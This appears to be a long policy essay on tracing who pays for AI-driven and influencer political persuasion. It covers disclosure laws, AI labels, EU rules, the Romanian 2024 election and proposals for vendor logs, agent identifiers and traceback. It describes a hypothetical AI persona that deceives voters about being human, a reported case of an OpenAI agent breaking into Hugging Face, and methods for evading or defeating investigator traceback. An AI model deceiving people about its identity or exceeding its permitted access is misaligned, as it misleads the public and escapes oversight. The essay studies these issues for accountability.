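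Greene also made videos attacking the opponent of Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts. Federal filings show no payment to him in that race, because federal campaigns do not have to report subcontractors. The public knows he received $3,500 only because a super PAC supporting Markey told the Times.

Greene says he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. That may well be true, but the money can still affect which of his opinions he makes videos about, and viewers can't allow for that if they don't know he was paid.

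For state races, California also requires influencers to disclose payments on the posts themselves. The Times found three posts with no disclosure from influencers paid by Katie Porter's campaign for governor. On seven more, viewers could find the disclosure only by opening a hidden section of the comments. TikTok bans paid political posts, so an influencer who openly discloses a payment, as California requires, risks having the video removed. One influencer, who received $22,000, said he and the campaign had agreed to put the notice in the comments for this reason, though he did not know why TikTok had hidden it.

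California's campaign finance regulator investigated undisclosed posts for Steyer but closed the case without fines, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026). Only three other states have disclosure rules for paid political posts, and none of the four can apply its rules to federal races. The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, requires influencers to disclose payments from brands but not from candidates.

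### Payers who ask for silence

In 2025 WIRED reported that Chorus, a group aligned with Democrats, was offering influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that barred them from revealing the arrangement. The money was linked to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal nonprofit that does not name its donors. A rule requiring the words "paid for by Chorus" would have revealed the payments but not the donors behind them.

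In June 2026 an agency called Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money for videos about rising costs. When she asked who was paying, the agency named Majority Forward, a nonprofit linked to the main Democratic super PAC for Senate races, but said her posts would not mention the group. This put Boyle off. The Times learned of the offer from her emails. Majority Forward replied that it had followed FEC rules, which is probably correct.

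Republicans have faced similar suspicions. A Kentucky newspaper found an apparently coordinated network of influencers promoting Nate Morris, a Republican Senate candidate, none of whom acknowledged being paid. The AI industry has used influencers too. WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was paying them to make videos presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Its donors aren't public either, so a label naming it, like one naming Chorus, wouldn't tell viewers who provided the money.

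NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether influencers would agree to such terms. In October 2026 it invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political influencers, offering up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate if they hid the payment. According to the results quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026), 21 replied that they were interested and did not object to hiding the payment, while five declined. The title of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes the 21 as having agreed, but they had only expressed interest by email. Some might have backed out before signing a contract, and some of the 60 may never have opened the email, so the test could overstate or understate how many would accept.

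Campaigns can reward content creators without giving them cash. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) describes the Dilley Meme Team, a network that posted a large amount of AI-generated content supporting Donald Trump during the 2024 election. The Trump campaign gave the network gifts, press credentials and behind-the-scenes footage. Weber proposes borrowing the Federal Trade Commission's test of a "material connection", which covers anything of value. The test would cover the Dilley network, but it could be difficult to apply to politics because campaigns routinely give keen supporters hats and good seats.

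### Many small accounts

Campaigns can also pay many little-known people instead of one famous one. In the spring of 2026 Paige Dunmeyer posted dozens of videos promoting Steyer in California. Weeks later, on another account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and encouraged people to vote for Haley Stevens, a Senate candidate. She then talked about affordability in Wisconsin on a third account. Corporate records show that she lives in Kansas City, Missouri.

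Dunmeyer worked through SideShift, a company that matches clients with people willing to make videos. Steyer's filings show he paid Dunmeyer $1,320. The Times found at least 87 people registered with SideShift who had posted in support of Steyer, Stevens or James Talarico. Most of their posts did not mention money. SideShift said it tells its creators to follow the disclosure rules that apply.

Someone watching one of these videos has no reason to suspect a campaign. The Times could connect Dunmeyer's accounts because the same woman appeared in all three. That clue would disappear if each account had a different AI-generated face. Linzer and colleagues mention a campaign already closer to that, in which bot accounts based in India post street interviews with Michigan voters for a fee.

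In June 2026 Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill that would make anyone paid by a candidate or political committee disclose the payment as clearly as traditional campaign materials do. He acknowledged that campaigns could hide payments under layers of vendors. If the bill covers only candidates and political committees, it could also miss a nonprofit like Citizens for Open Rivers.

### AI labels

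Joan would learn from an AI label how a message was made, but not who ordered it. In one 2026 ad, an AI-generated Talarico appears to read out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The video is labelled "AI-generated", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Voters could also tell who was behind the ad, but only because the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released it under its own name. The AI label would have been just as accurate if Citizens for Open Rivers had paid for the video.

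More than 30 states had laws on AI-made media in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. Most require a label on deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of real people. Some ban deceptive deepfakes, and others let people sue over the use of their face or voice. Pete does not imitate a real person, so these laws would mostly not apply to him.

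In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for it, but only if the candidate knows who that is. A hidden sponsor is therefore also harder to punish for leaving out the label. Officials did not have this problem in the case that OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, describes as a test of the state's law. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress, posted the AI videos himself, so officials knew whom to investigate.

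The Wesleyan Media Project tracked how often AI-made ads carried a label during 2026. Its May figures are in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and its September figures are in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg reported the October count.

| Count | AI-made ads found | Share with an AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 33 | 48% |
| September | 164 | 31% |
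| October | 220 | Under 30% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the project finds some of its ads by searching for AI labels. In September, ads without a label accounted for 78% of the spending, so bigger campaigns seem to have been less likely to use one. Most of these omissions may have been legal. No federal rule required an AI label on any of the $187 million of AI ads that Deck reported for the midterms, and state laws often apply only to deceptive content in the last weeks before a vote.

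For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber started from a list of 12,977 candidates in American elections and collected text and images from their websites, X accounts and emails from 2023 to 2025. AI detectors flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images. Two of the researchers then examined 505 X posts with flagged images and found no AI notice from the candidate or the platform on any of them. On the campaign websites they found one notice, which did not specify which content was AI-made.

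The image detector's false alarms weaken the finding about images. The researchers tested it on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had classed as AI-made. It flagged about 18 of the other 170, or roughly one in ten. At that rate, false alarms alone could explain all the images it flagged in the campaign material, and many of the 505 posts may not have needed a notice. The earlier study also misclassified some pictures, so the real error rate may be lower.

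Spending reports were no better as a guide. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, and the detectors found no AI content from 48% of them. Many of the tools were for organising phone calls or sending texts. Spending reports also miss candidates who use free chatbots, because they have no payment to report.

The study also compared candidates in the same state before and after it passed an AI law, allowing for changes elsewhere in the same years. Overall, the laws made no detectable difference to how much AI content candidates used. Candidates for federal office used slightly less once their state had a law, while candidates for state office, over whom states have more authority, did not. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the laws caused the drop. Since most of the laws target deceptive content, they could have reduced deepfakes without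 affecting the total.

### Courts and the federal government

California's attempt at a stricter law failed in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI imitation of her voice. The state soon banned materially deceptive election content but allowed parody that carried a notice. Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks. The notice had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, so on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down, along with another that required large platforms to remove or label such content. According to Wiley, a court has also overturned Hawaii's law for failing to protect satire.

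These rulings concern notices about AI. Courts have accepted notices about who paid much more readily. A satirist can reasonably object to an AI notice that ruins the joke, but an advertiser has less reason to object to showing the payer's name for four seconds.

Pete would come closer to breaking California's older law on bots, in force since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The operator can comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, without naming a client. The state's attorney general is the law's main enforcer but brought no publicly known case in its first six years. To prove a violation, the state would have to show that software ran the account and that the operator intended to mislead people, so it would have to trace the account first.

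According to The Regulatory Review, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The task force can't repeal a law by itself, but a state may hesitate to start enforcing one it expects to have to defend.

### Do AI labels make messages less persuasive?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

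The same may be true of video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone admitting to wrongdoing. Many people relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even when they had read a warning that it was fake and believed the warning.

When Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) tested AI labels on political ads, viewers thought worse of the candidate who had made the ad, including when it attacked an opponent. Advertisers therefore have a reason to leave the label off wherever the law allows. But viewers can only blame the candidate if they know whose ad it is, so a candidate who benefits from an ad by an unknown group may escape the blame.

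The experiments on donors' names were more useful to Joan, because naming the donors removed the advantage that unknown groups had over candidates. Those studies used different ads and different people, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the AI experiments. It still seems reasonable that people care more about a speaker's motives than about the software used, especially since an AI-written argument may be accurate.

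### Two sets of rules in Europe

The European Union treats AI labels and sponsor labels separately. Article 50 of its AI Act, due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires AI companies to let people know when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-made output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with existing systems until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but did not propose the same delay for people who publish deepfakes.

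Article 50 also covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Dunn's consultant could review Pete's posts in seconds, but taking responsibility for them would mean giving a name. Neither the label nor the exception would require the consultant to mention Dunn.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires every political ad to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and, where there is one, the entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A longer notice must show how much the ad cost and whether the money came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU. Agencies and other firms in the chain must collect this information and pass it to whoever publishes the ad. The rules cover paid influencers as well as television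 and print.

Under the regulation, a "sponsor" is whoever an ad is made for, which could be an intermediary. If Dunn ran his campaign in Europe, the label would show Citizens for Open Rivers. It would also show Dunn if he controlled the nonprofit, but a $2 million gift doesn't necessarily give him control. Someone who only donates to an independent group may never be named. The rule is weaker than Arizona's, which requires tracing the money to whoever earned it, though it identifies the controlling owner of a shell company more directly.

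Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect. Both blamed the rules, with Meta citing unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. Voters therefore see no sponsor labels on two of Europe's largest advertising systems, because those systems no longer sell political ads. Parties can still post for free, and anyone can still pay influencers, who must disclose the payment but are much harder for regulators to monitor than two companies. The withdrawal also stopped new European political ads from being added to the two companies' ad libraries, which makes it harder for researchers to trace the money.

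### Romania's 2024 election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a right-wing candidate few Romanians had heard of weeks earlier, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He reported spending nothing on his campaign. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, citing suspected manipulation and possible interference by a foreign state. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods apparently used to promote him on TikTok: a coordinated network of accounts that generated fake engagement, at least one undisclosed campaign by small influencers, and gifts of money during livestreams.

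The influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters named Georgescu. Romanian intelligence documents compared the campaign to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. Then the investigative site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for the campaign through an agency called Kensington Communication. The agency had found the influencers through FameUp, an online marketplace. The party said that others had hijacked its campaign to benefit Georgescu.

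The EU's sponsor label was not yet compulsory. If it had been, and everyone who published a paid ad had complied, it would have helped with one of the three methods.

| Method | Who paid, as far as is known | Name on an EU sponsor label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influencers describing an ideal president | The National Liberal Party, according to Snoop.ro | The party |
| Fake accounts boosting Georgescu | Unknown | Probably none, because covert operators would not have labelled their posts |
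| Livestream gifts | At least one wealthy Romanian TikTok user | Probably none, because a gift is not an order for an ad |

A label saying that the Liberals had paid for the influencers' videos would have been useful, because viewers would have had reason to wonder why so many comments recommended someone else. But the influencers had agencies, contracts and invoices, which is also why journalists could trace them within weeks.

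The livestream gifts are harder to classify. According to the intelligence documents, a user called "bogpr" gave about $381,000 to other TikTok users in the month before the vote. Prosecutors later accused the man behind the account, Bogdan Peșchir, of corrupting voters, which he denied. If he was spending his own money, he was a sponsor as well as an intermediary, but a recipient might have thought he was just a generous viewer.

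The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024. Outsiders have had less information. Goanta and colleagues point out that journalists had to collect TikTok data themselves or use other companies' tools, and that the intelligence agencies did not clearly explain how they reached their conclusions.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to see large platforms' internal data to study certain risks, including risks to elections. Researchers apply through a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland or the Netherlands, then decides what to request, and the platform can ask for changes. Researchers have to specify the data in advance without knowing what the platform stores, so someone studying Romania might ask for gift records and a list of accounts that shared devices, but miss another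 record that would connect the fake accounts to their operator. TikTok's records could show which account bought the gifts, but if someone reimbursed the account's owner, investigators would have to find that in the owner's bank statements.

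## What would an attribution rule for AI persuasion have to say?

Tracing the livestream gifts in Romania would require TikTok's records to find the account and a bank's records to find who, if anyone, reimbursed its owner. The records of Dunn's campaign are spread even more widely, among an AI company, a software company, a consultant, a nonprofit and their banks. A rule meant to expose him would have to make some of them keep records and hand them over. Its drafter would have to decide how large a campaign must be before the duty applies, who has the duty, what a person must have known to be punished, and how much of the information Joan can see.

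### How large a campaign must be

Existing laws mostly measure a campaign by its cost. Federal reporting of independent expenditures begins at $250 a year, and Arizona's tracing rule begins at $25,000, or $50,000 for a statewide campaign. At current AI prices, a sponsor could buy a lot of persuasion without reaching these thresholds.

Suppose Pete's software replies to Joan ten times at 294 words a reply, the length the AI produced in the 2026 experiments, and Joan writes 30 words each time. The consultant's standing instructions are 1,500 words long. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Each time Joan writes, the software sends the model the instructions and the whole conversation so far. Over the ten replies, the model therefore reads about 40,000 tokens and writes about 4,000.

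The table applies that estimate to autumn 2026 prices from OpenAI, Anthropic and the launch page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read and written | One conversation | Conversations for $250 | Conversations for $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | 0.6 cents | 42,000 | 8.3 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | 6 cents | 4,200 | 830,000 |
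| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | 12 cents | 2,100 | 420,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | 48 cents | 520 | 104,000 |

Dunn's 20,000 conversations would cost about $120 with GPT-6 Luna, which is below the federal threshold, and about $9,600 with Claude Fable 5.2. These figures leave out hidden reasoning, which would raise the cost, and discounts for repeated text, which would lower it. A cheap model can still persuade people, as the small Llama model in the 2025 experiments moved them by about 6 points even without help from a second model.

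Speech costs more. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its GPT-Live 1 voice model, so a 14-minute call would cost 70 cents, plus the phone line and any other model used in the call. Arizona's $50,000 would still buy up to about 71,000 calls.

Tokens are only a small part of the bill, though. The consultant charges a fee, and finding 20,000 strangers willing to talk probably costs far more than talking to them. Arizona also counts the research and design behind a message, so Dunn's $2 million would cross its threshold many times over. A spending threshold is therefore much more effective against a rich sponsor who buys services than against an operator who does everything himself.

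A drafter could instead count conversations, which would be new. A threshold of 1,000 automated conversations for one client would cover Dunn's campaign whatever it cost, and the software company could count them exactly. An operator might split the work among several vendors, so the rule would have to combine everything done for the same client, as Arizona combines the spending of groups under common control. Counting views would be easier because platforms already do it, but if a million people read the post by Dunn's employee about the ruined river, she would have to file a report just because the post was popular.

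Two proposals define their scope without numbers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests concentrating identification requirements on activities where AI has a large effect on the world, such as moving large sums of money or contacting people. Hacking But Legal proposes a federal crime of covert paid influence that would apply only to elections, foreign interference operations and a short list of officially named emergencies. These limits would protect ordinary political talk but leave out federal rulemaking, so the law would not cover Dunn's 20,000 invented anglers.

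The rule would have to make a similar choice about penalties. Fines set as a multiple of the money spent shrink as software gets cheaper. The FCC calculated Steve Kramer's fine for the fake Biden robocalls from a base of $1,000 a call. At that rate, 20,000 undisclosed conversations could bring a fine of $20 million, though the rule would need a lower rate for people who made an honest mistake.

### Who carries the duty

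| Who | Duties already in force somewhere | Proposed duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Arizona: large donors must say where their money came from when a campaign group asks | Criminal liability for financing a covert campaign that knowingly spreads falsehoods (Hacking But Legal) |
| Campaign or consultant | Foreign clients: register under FARA. Washington State: report the vendor, price and target audience of ads that use synthetic media | Itemised reports of all AI spending and its purpose (Gueorguieva and colleagues) |
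| AI company | Mostly voluntary customer checks and logs | Checks on foreign customers (US Commerce Department); log searches on request (Chocron and colleagues) |
| Platform | European Union: label political ads with the sponsor's name | Keep records of the sponsorship deals it brokers (Hacking But Legal) |

The sponsor knows the most and has the best reason to lie. An AI company usually knows nothing about Dunn, but it has no reason to protect him. This is an argument for giving everyone in the chain a small duty, as telephone rules do. Each company would only have to know who its own customer was, and an investigator could work backwards from Pete one company at a time.

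Platforms could help less with tracing sponsors than it seems. In the Tenet Media case, according to Hacking But Legal, the Russian money passed through shell companies in Turkey, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates, and YouTube saw only finished videos. The essay therefore proposes requiring platforms to keep records only of deals they handled themselves. It no longer proposes making them build a "paid sponsor" label, because a court might treat a compulsory design feature as forced speech.

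### Itemised reports of AI spending

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that spending reports often lump AI tools with other software. They propose a separate entry for AI that states what the campaign used it for. Washington State already requires something similar for political advertising, but its rule doesn't necessarily cover AI that writes web pages, analyses voters or contacts them.

A candidate may not know that a hired designer or consultant uses AI, as the same paper points out. A rule could require campaigns to ask, and to report subcontractors too. California already requires subcontractor reporting, which let reporters follow Tom Steyer's influencer payments through three firms. Such a rule would make it harder to hide the firm behind Pete inside a payment for "media strategy". A campaign that used free tools would still have no payment to report, and a group that doesn't have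 to file spending reports would have no report in which to disclose its use of AI.

### Checking customers and keeping logs

Banks must find out who their customers are, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this with the need to connect AI agents (AI systems that act on their own) to the people responsible for them. It gives the example of a log in which an intruder identifies itself as a version of Claude. The log would not show that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, because the agent could belong to any Anthropic customer.

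AI companies already check some customers' identities. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a business may have to supply its legal name, address and tax number, and that an individual can verify only one account. But OpenAI asks for this only for access to certain products or features, and customers who fail can keep the access they already had. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for a passport or similar document in a few situations. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy announced that June would affect a small number of users with flagged accounts, as a step short of suspension.

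Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) describes a rule, proposed that January, that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, mainly to learn who was training AI models in American data centres. The rule would not cover Dunn and his consultant, who are Americans and want to write posts rather than train models.

Names are useful only if the company can still connect them to a message. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days. Investigators learned Kramer's name from a subpoenaed company 17 days after his calls, so 30 days might be enough for an investigator who starts at once, but New York's attorney general needed years to reconstruct the fake net neutrality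 comments. A rule could require AI companies to keep billing records for several years, delete conversations much sooner, and freeze the relevant ones when an investigator asks.

The AI company would verify the software company that created Pete but not that company's clients, so the duty would also have to bind firms that resell AI. The Biden robocalls got their false grade because each company took its customer's word, so a reseller would need to check its clients against something other than their own statements, such as the bank account used to pay the bill.

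### A telephone-style traceback for AI

Someone who receives a message from Pete doesn't know which AI company to ask, and the AI company can't see where its model's words end up. The same gap appeared in 2026 when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face saw the attack and OpenAI noticed odd behaviour in one of its tests, but neither connected the two until their investigations met. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the episode in *Who Owns This Agent?* to argue for a standard tracing procedure.

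In Chocron and colleagues' method, an authorised investigator, who might work for the police or a platform's abuse team, replies to Pete and mentions a fishing lure with an invented name. If Pete's software passes the reply to a hosted model, the name appears in the AI company's logs. The investigator then asks the company to search a few minutes of logs for the name, and the company finds the account that received it. The researchers report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide.

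A careful operator could filter messages before they reach the model, rewriting them and removing strange names. To get past such a filter, the investigator puts the bait in the message's meaning, for example by using an unusual combination of topic and tone. The filter can't remove that without also removing what Pete needs to give a sensible answer. In tests on communication, web and hacking agents, the method still found the right session after attempts to disguise the bait.

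The search would work on Pete only if he reads replies. It would not work on comments sent to a federal agency unless the agency wrote back and the software answered. For one-way messages, an investigator could ask AI companies whether their models produced the text, though small edits would make an exact match fail.

Traceback also depends on AI companies cooperating. Telephone traceback works partly because carriers can refuse traffic from a carrier that doesn't cooperate. Nothing similar would happen to an AI company, so the rule would need its own penalty.

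### Identifiers for agents and proof of personhood

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, with information attached about the system and its history. In their example, a user tells one agent to run an influence campaign, and it starts many others, each aimed at a different person. If every new agent's identifier points back to the first, an investigator who catches one can find the rest. The record could also include the user's name in a form that only government authorities can read.

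*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), published a few months earlier, had already proposed linking an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer. The idea has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists traceable identity as a principle and proposes that agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the scholar Werbach with three levels of registration. The lowest gives the agent a number, the next records its purpose and the deployer responsible for it in return for legal protections, and the highest adds a financial bond. These proposals remain mostly plans, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

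An identifier could be stolen or copied, and investigators might then accuse the wrong person. Chan and colleagues accept this and say that an identifier should not be the only evidence. They also recommend limited experiments rather than a universal requirement, and would still let agents without identifiers use online services. That is sensible for shopping assistants, but Dunn's consultant could easily choose not to use an identifier, because it would reveal that Pete, who claims to be a retired boatman, is software.

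Proof of personhood instead asks humans to show that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that would let a person do this on a website without revealing who they are. If a social network allowed one account per credential, the consultant would need 400 willing people to create 400 anglers.

This would suit Dunn's employee better than a real-name rule, because she could stay anonymous and still count as one person. It wouldn't identify Dunn, but it would make it harder for him to exaggerate how many people agree with him, which is most of the harm in the public comments. The consultant might rent credentials from people who need the money, though the 400 people renting them out would at least be witnesses again. Anyone unable to get a credential could be kept from speaking online.

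### What the sponsor must have known

A rule could punish sponsors only when they knew directly about the deception, which is the standard that spared the broadband companies behind the fake net neutrality comments. Such a rule protects sponsors who were deceived themselves, but it also rewards those who avoid asking what their intermediaries are doing.

Hacking But Legal proposes a crime meant to fix this. Prosecutors would have to prove a payment, concealment of the sponsor, a false statement of fact that mattered to the message, knowledge or recklessness about the falsehood, and one of the listed settings. A defendant who believed something was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it would count as knowing it. Carelessness or mere failure to investigate would not be enough.

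The broadband companies might escape under that standard too, because a prosecutor would have to show that they actually suspected fraud, not just that they ignored warning signs. The proposal also leaves a large gap by requiring a falsehood. An AI that conceals its sponsor but uses only accurate facts would commit no crime. Pete's claim to have fished the river for thirty years is false, but his statistics about river jobs might all be correct.

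According to the essay, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh objects that courts should distrust forced attribution of political speech more than forced attribution of advertising, and that governments would use such a law selectively against speakers they dislike. The essay answers that an investigation could begin only with evidence about money, such as a payment through a shell company, not with what someone said. This would stop a prosecutor from opening a case because a video went viral, but not from scrutinizing the bank transfers of the president's opponents more closely. The essay itself criticizes the government for redirecting FARA towards those opponents.

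At the other extreme, strict liability would make Dunn responsible for whatever his vendors did, much as the law on automated calls did with Kramer. Strict liability would be most likely to hurt small charities with dishonest vendors.

Each of these standards could carry a different consequence. Anyone who paid for a campaign could have to correct the public record and withdraw invented comments, whatever they knew. Sponsors who ignored obvious warning signs, such as a guaranteed number of citizens' letters, could be fined. Only those who knew could face prison. A sponsor who had kept proof that the commenters consented could avoid the fines. No single law combines these measures for AI persuasion, though each resembles an existing rule or recommendation.

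### What Joan sees and what investigators see

In a private conversation, a sponsor's name is most useful in the conversation itself. A rule could require any AI that talks to voters for a client to name the client at the start and to answer truthfully when someone asks who is paying. The operator could comply by adding one line to the AI's standing instructions. Dunn would have that line name Citizens for Open Rivers, so the rule would need an Arizona-style definition of the original source to require his name.

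Reporters also have the problem that no two voters see the same words. FARA already requires foreign agents to file what they publish. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a copy of its standing instructions, perhaps with a random sample of conversations with the voters' details removed. Campaigns would object that this reveals their strategy to opponents. Publishing the instructions after the election would meet that objection, but voters could not use them in deciding how to vote.

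Customer names and full logs are much more sensitive. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) criticises most current identity schemes for revealing the person behind an agent to platforms, trading partners or the public. It explores a design for China's national system of agent identities that hides the person's name from all three and reveals it only to a lawful authority following due process. How well this protects people would depend on the courts supervising that authority.

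People have reason to worry even about records that officials promise to keep private. California, for example, accidentally released confidential donor lists. According to Hacking But Legal, the government used FARA in the 1960s to demand registration from civil rights activists with barely any foreign connection. The essay proposes requiring a court order, limited to a named target and a set period, for private messages and subscriber names. It would also ban broad keyword searches.

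A traceback search is hard to reconcile with that ban, because the investigator doesn't know the target's name and the AI company has to look through every customer's logs for a few minutes of activity. A search for an invented fishing lure should match almost nobody by accident, so it intrudes little on other customers. A search for bait based on topic and tone could match innocent people discussing the same subject. A drafter could allow searches for unique strings on an investigator's request and require a judge's approval for other searches.

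### Four designs against the cases on record

The table below assumes that established companies and registered groups would obey each rule, and that operators who were already hiding would not. Each cell shows what the rule would have added to what became public anyway. The AI label could resemble Representative Shontel Brown's bill of October 2026, which, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues, would require a written notice or an "AI" symbol on altered audio and video of candidates.

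| Case and missing link | AI label only | Sponsor disclaimer | Original-source reporting | Vendor records with traceback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky primary ads, 2026: who funded Tamarack Aspen | Nothing | Nothing, since the PAC's name was known | Tamarack Aspen's donors | At most, the firm that made the ads |
| Public First Action's super PACs, 2026: the nonprofit's donors | Nothing | Nothing | The large donors | Nothing |
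| Josh Greene's videos helping Senator Markey: who paid | Nothing | The super PAC | Donors to the super PAC, but not its payment to Greene | Nothing |
| Biden robocall, 2024: Kramer | Nothing | Nothing, since he ignored an existing rule | Nothing | The magician, who could name Kramer |
| Net neutrality comments, 2017: the broadband industry | Nothing | Broadband for America, if the rule covered comments | Its member companies, if the rule covered comments | Nothing |
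| Los Angeles gas heater emails, 2025: Klink's client | Whether AI wrote them | The client or an intermediary, if the rule covered comments | The client's funders too, if the rule covered comments | Whether AI wrote them, and the client if CiviClick had to record it |
| STOIC, 2024: the Israeli ministry | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond STOIC |
| 100 personas run with Claude, 2025: operator and clients | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A verified name for the operator |
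| X accounts found by Clemson, 2024: everyone | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | An OpenAI account, until the switch to Dolphin |
| Clock Tower X, 2025–26: the sponsor's name for chatbot users | Nothing | Nothing, since the chatbot left it out | Nothing | Nothing |

An AI label would not have identified anyone. Original-source reporting works best when the money passes through groups that file reports, and vendor records work best when nobody files anything, so the two complement each other. But the results depend on who is assumed to obey the rules. If Tamarack Aspen had lied about its donors, for example, its cell would also be empty.

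The STOIC row shows that the client can remain unknown even when both are in place. OpenAI and Meta identified the firm without any new rule, but not its client. Requiring persuasion firms to record their clients would help with CiviClick, an American company, but an Israeli company working for its own government could ignore the requirement.

The Clock Tower X case needs a different remedy, because the sponsor had registered and labelled its websites. A rule could require chatbots to repeat a sponsor notice whenever they cite a page that carries one. The notices would have to be in a standard machine-readable format, and an answer drawn from thirty pages might have room for only a few of them. This would still be one of the easier changes, since the sponsor's name is already on the page.

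### Models, operators and regulators beyond the rule's reach

An operator who runs a model on his own computers has no vendor account to trace, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method. But many people who use open models rent them from hosting companies that have accounts and can keep logs. A consultant using Dolphin through such a company would be traceable if the rule covered hosting companies. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites, that would issue identifiers to people running their own agents. It would help honest users avoid exclusion, but the consultant would have no reason to apply.

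Foreign operators can also ignore most of the duties. In September 2025, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, described AI personas that built psychological profiles of their targets and adapted to them. One file covered 117 members of Congress, according to The Regulatory Review. No American reporting rule would have made GoLaxy publish that file. American law can reach the AI companies, platforms and payment firms that foreign operators use, so a rule would work better against campaigns that depend on those companies.

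Any design a legislature chooses will burden small speakers. Under a universal identity check, Dunn's employee would have to put her passport on file before a chatbot could help her improve a post about the river that complains about her employer. SC Media reports that users have already criticised how Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic, handles data. Limiting checks to customers who run automated messaging for others would exempt her and still cover the software company behind Pete.

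AI companies would also learn a lot about political campaigns if they had to watch for covert ones. Suppose a group that supports strict AI regulation drafts its messages with ChatGPT. A duty to monitor would encourage OpenAI, whose president helps fund opponents of such regulation, to read the group's plans. Searching logs only when an outside investigator asks would reduce that risk, as would a ban on using the results outside the investigation.

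Finally, the rule would have to say who enforces it. Hacking But Legal would put civil penalties for ordinary nondisclosure in an agency that "still has a quorum" and leave criminal enforcement to two existing sections of the Justice Department, which would publish how many cases they declined. The department answers to the president, so publishing the numbers might expose favouritism without preventing it. Duties that need no vote are harder to disable. The rule could require AI companies to answer tracing requests from any state attorney general or court, and it could let voters deceived by an undisclosed campaign sue, as three voters did after the Biden robocalls. But Kramer never answered that lawsuit and says he won't pay, so even a rule that avoids the FEC would need a court that can make violators pay.
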